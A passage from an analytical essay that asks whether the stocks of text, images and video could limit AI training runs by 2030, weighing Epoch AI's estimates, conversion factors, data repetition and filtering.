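The amount of text is about as uncertain as the conversion factor. In a summary of their projection, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A better conversion factor would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty in the total.

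### Whether data would limit training by 2030

Epoch AI concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will be feasible by 2030 and that electric power will probably be the first limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run needs about 816 trillion tokens. The 2024 stock would reach this amount if each image and each second of video were worth 16 tokens. If all the stocks grow by half before 2030, as Epoch AI expects of the indexed web, about 2 tokens each would be enough.

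The difference between 22 and 290 tokens in the table does not affect whether data would stop a run of this size. That changes if developers use more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times as many tokens per parameter a reasonable choice. Sparse models could also need more data for the same compute, since each token passes through only some of their parameters. Epoch AI says a given stock might then support only a tenth as much compute, though it considers scaling laws for sparse models poorly understood.

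| Kind of training run, 2 × 10^29 operations | Data needed (trillion tokens) | Factor needed, 2024 stock | Factor needed, stock grown by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 816 | 16 | 2 |
| Five times as many tokens per parameter | 1,826 | 66 | 36 |
| Sparse model, a tenth of the compute for the same data | 2,582 | 104 | 61 |

In the last two rows, 22 tokens would be too few and 290 would be more than enough. These rows are also more realistic, because many developers now train sparse models and depart from the Chinchilla rule to reduce later costs.

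A developer who runs out of data can still train a larger model on the same amount, with lower returns, so none of these thresholds is a hard limit. Epoch AI calculates that developers could undertrain models by a factor of up to 3,000 before the gain from further scaling fell to a tenth of its usual value.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Treating images and seconds of video alike is one of several assumptions behind the total. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest as before.

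| Assumption | Total at 22 tokens (trillion) | Total at 290 tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 940 | 6,300 |
| A second of video is worth a seventh of an image | 751 | 3,814 |
| Video counts only as speech, at 3 tokens per second | 750 | 3,430 |
| Half of the images are near-duplicates | 830 | 4,850 |
| Only a fifth of the images pass a quality filter | 764 | 3,980 |

The one-seventh ratio comes from Epoch AI's own file sizes for photographs and video. It is rough, but some reduction is surely right because video is so repetitive.

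Speech is the only part of the visual stock that needs no conversion factor, since transcripts are ordinary text tokens. Ten trillion seconds of video at 3 tokens per second give 30 trillion tokens, twice the size of Llama 3's training set but only 6% of the text on the indexed web. This estimate is high because it assumes that someone is speaking in every second of every video. If speech takes up half the time, which is the upper end of the range in the 2022 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper, the transcripts come to 15 trillion tokens.

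The rows for images allow for duplicates, which Epoch AI removed from its 500 trillion text tokens but not from its 10 trillion images. The image figure is ten years of photography at about a trillion pictures a year, and many of those must be repeated shots of the same scene. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many, so the fractions one half and one fifth are only illustrations.

A quality filter changes the share of images and video in the total only if it removes a different fraction of them than of text. If developers discard 80% of everything, the total falls to a fifth, but that share stays the same. How much text a filter should keep is also unsettled. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. Jha and colleagues describe a widely used dataset, DCLM-Baseline, that keeps 2.4% of a raw collection of 280 trillion tokens, although that figure includes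 the removal of duplicates.

Jha and colleagues also found that training once on unfiltered text worked better than training 32 times on the part that passed a strict filter, and they expect a filter between these extremes to work best. A developer short of images would presumably relax the filter too, so the usable share of images depends on how scarce they are.

Combining two of the changes makes the conversion factor much less important. If video counts only as speech and a fifth of the images are usable, the total is 534 trillion tokens at a factor of 2, 574 trillion at 22 and 1,110 trillion at 290. The highest compute figure is then about 4 times the lowest, instead of 136 times. Much of the conversion factor's effect comes from applying it to all video and every photograph ever taken.

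### The high-end case with fewer useful repeats

In Epoch AI's high-end example, images and video start at 4 quadrillion tokens. Doubling this stock, filtering out 80% and counting ten passes over the rest gives 16 quadrillion. If all the repeats of an image together add only as much as one fresh pass, as Khandelwal and colleagues found, the visual data are worth 3.2 quadrillion tokens instead of 16. Text makes up 0.8 quadrillion tokens after filtering, and the next table combines the visual result with different values for repeating that text.

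| Value of ten passes, in fresh passes | Text (quadrillion tokens) | Images and video (quadrillion tokens) | Total (quadrillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for everything, as in Epoch AI's example | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 for text, 2 for images and video | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 7.8 for text, 2 for images and video | 6.2 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 for text, 2 for images and video | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

The value of 7.8 comes from the formula Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to repeated text, and 5 is the highest value Villalobos and colleagues allow in their projection. With the lower value for repeated images, the visual share of the total drops from two thirds in the original example to between 29% and 44%. The upper end of Epoch AI's range would then depend more on text than on images and video.

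Ten passes would also be a poor use of compute. By the same formula, two passes over the images provide the equivalent of 2.6 quadrillion tokens, out of a possible 3.2 quadrillion. The other eight would take four times as much computation as the first two to add the remaining 0.6 quadrillion.

The figure of one additional pass may not hold for the models developers would train in 2030. Khandelwal and colleagues measured it only on small sparse models, though it was fairly stable in those experiments. When they left out one model size at a time, the average was 1.14 additional passes instead of 1.00, which would raise the 3.2 quadrillion to 3.4 quadrillion. They also did not test video, and they leave long videos to future work.

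Sparse models also lose more from repeated text than dense ones do, so a dense model might get more out of repeated images. Mixing in fresh text could also help, but the evidence from Jha and colleagues is discouraging. They found that mixing in fresh web pages reduced the harm from repeating academic papers but not from repeating program code, perhaps because code is less like web text. Images differ from web text even more than code does. In Khandelwal and colleagues' repetition runs, images made up at most a quarter of the tokens and the rest was text, yet the repeats quickly lost their value.

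### If images and video add nothing to language ability

All these calculations assume that visual data can replace text at some positive rate. For language ability the right rate may be zero, as the comparison of real and blank images suggested. Khandelwal and colleagues similarly found that, with the amount of text held equal, the loss on text was almost the same whether the model saw all fresh images or a smaller set several times. The additional fresh images did improve its prediction of images.

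In that case, the date at which text runs out does not change. Villalobos and colleagues expect models to use the full stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers use five times as many tokens per parameter. Counting images and video together with text, at 290 tokens per image or second of video, would move the median to about 2031. A developer who relied on the later date to plan for better writing or reasoning would run short of text about three years earlier than planned.

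The visual data would still support training for visual skills. Epoch AI suggests that developers might put more resources into image models if text became scarce while images remained plentiful. Estimating how long that supply would last requires no conversion factor, because supply and use can both be counted in images or seconds of video.

BAAI's collection for Emu3.5 had about 500 million images with descriptions and 24.6 billion seconds of video. Epoch AI's figures for the stock are about 20,000 times as large for images and 400 times as large for video. If such collections grew 2.4-fold a year, as training sets for language models have, they would reach the stock of images in about 11 years and the stock of video in about 7. Image and video collections may grow at a different rate, and removing duplicates and unsuitable material from the stock would shorten both periods. Even so, a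 single date for text, images and video would hide the difference between these periods and the much earlier date for text.

### One total or several

There is a good case for a combined figure. A developer who trains one model on text, images and sound spends compute on every token, and can still train on one kind of data when another is in short supply. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open multimodal model, shows that the training program hardly needs to distinguish between them. The model's tokenizers turn images and sound into entries in an enlarged vocabulary, which pass through the same data loader as text. According to the paper, an image is to the model like a document in an unfamiliar language.

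A total meant to measure compute should use the number of tokens the model processes. For a model like Chameleon, that is 1,024 per image, so the bottom row of the first table applies, assuming each second of video adds one frame. Training on all of that data under the Chinchilla rule would take about 660 times the compute that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, so by this measure developers would not run out of data this decade. But the same total would be a very poor estimate of how much text the images could replace.

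Even within one model, whether an image token counts as a data point can depend on the training stage. From its second stage onward, *Apertus 1.5* computes the loss only on text. Our World in Data says that Epoch AI usually counts the smallest unit that triggers a model update. By that definition, an image token would count in the first stage if the model predicts it there, but not in the second, although processing it takes about the same compute in both.

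The mixture of data in a training run sets another limit. Epoch AI lists image shares of 37% for Chameleon, 17% for Qwen-VL and, according to unconfirmed reports, 15% for GPT-4. If visual data stayed at no more than 40% of the total, a developer with 500 trillion text tokens could use at most 333 trillion visual ones, for a total of 833 trillion. Any conversion factor above about 17 would then make no difference, because the developer couldn't use the additional images without changing the mixture. Such a change is possible, since only about a fifth of Emu3.5's training data was plain text. But BAAI built Emu3.5 to predict images and video, and a developer who mainly wants a better language model has less reason to use so little plain text.

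Khandelwal and colleagues give an example in which a developer has enough tokens in total but too few image and audio tokens. The developer has 15 trillion unique tokens of text, 1 trillion of images and 0.5 trillion of audio, or 16.5 trillion in all, and wants to train a sparse model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer values all three kinds of data equally, the paper's formula recommends using only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and going through the images 2.6 times and the audio 5.3 times.

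The formula is far outside its tested range here, and the audio is repeated many more times than the two or so the paper advises. The direction of the result is still plausible, because the value of more data depends on what the developer wants the model to do. This developer would leave over 5 trillion text tokens unused while running short of images and sound. With the same 16.5 trillion tokens, a developer interested only in language would use all the text and still need more.
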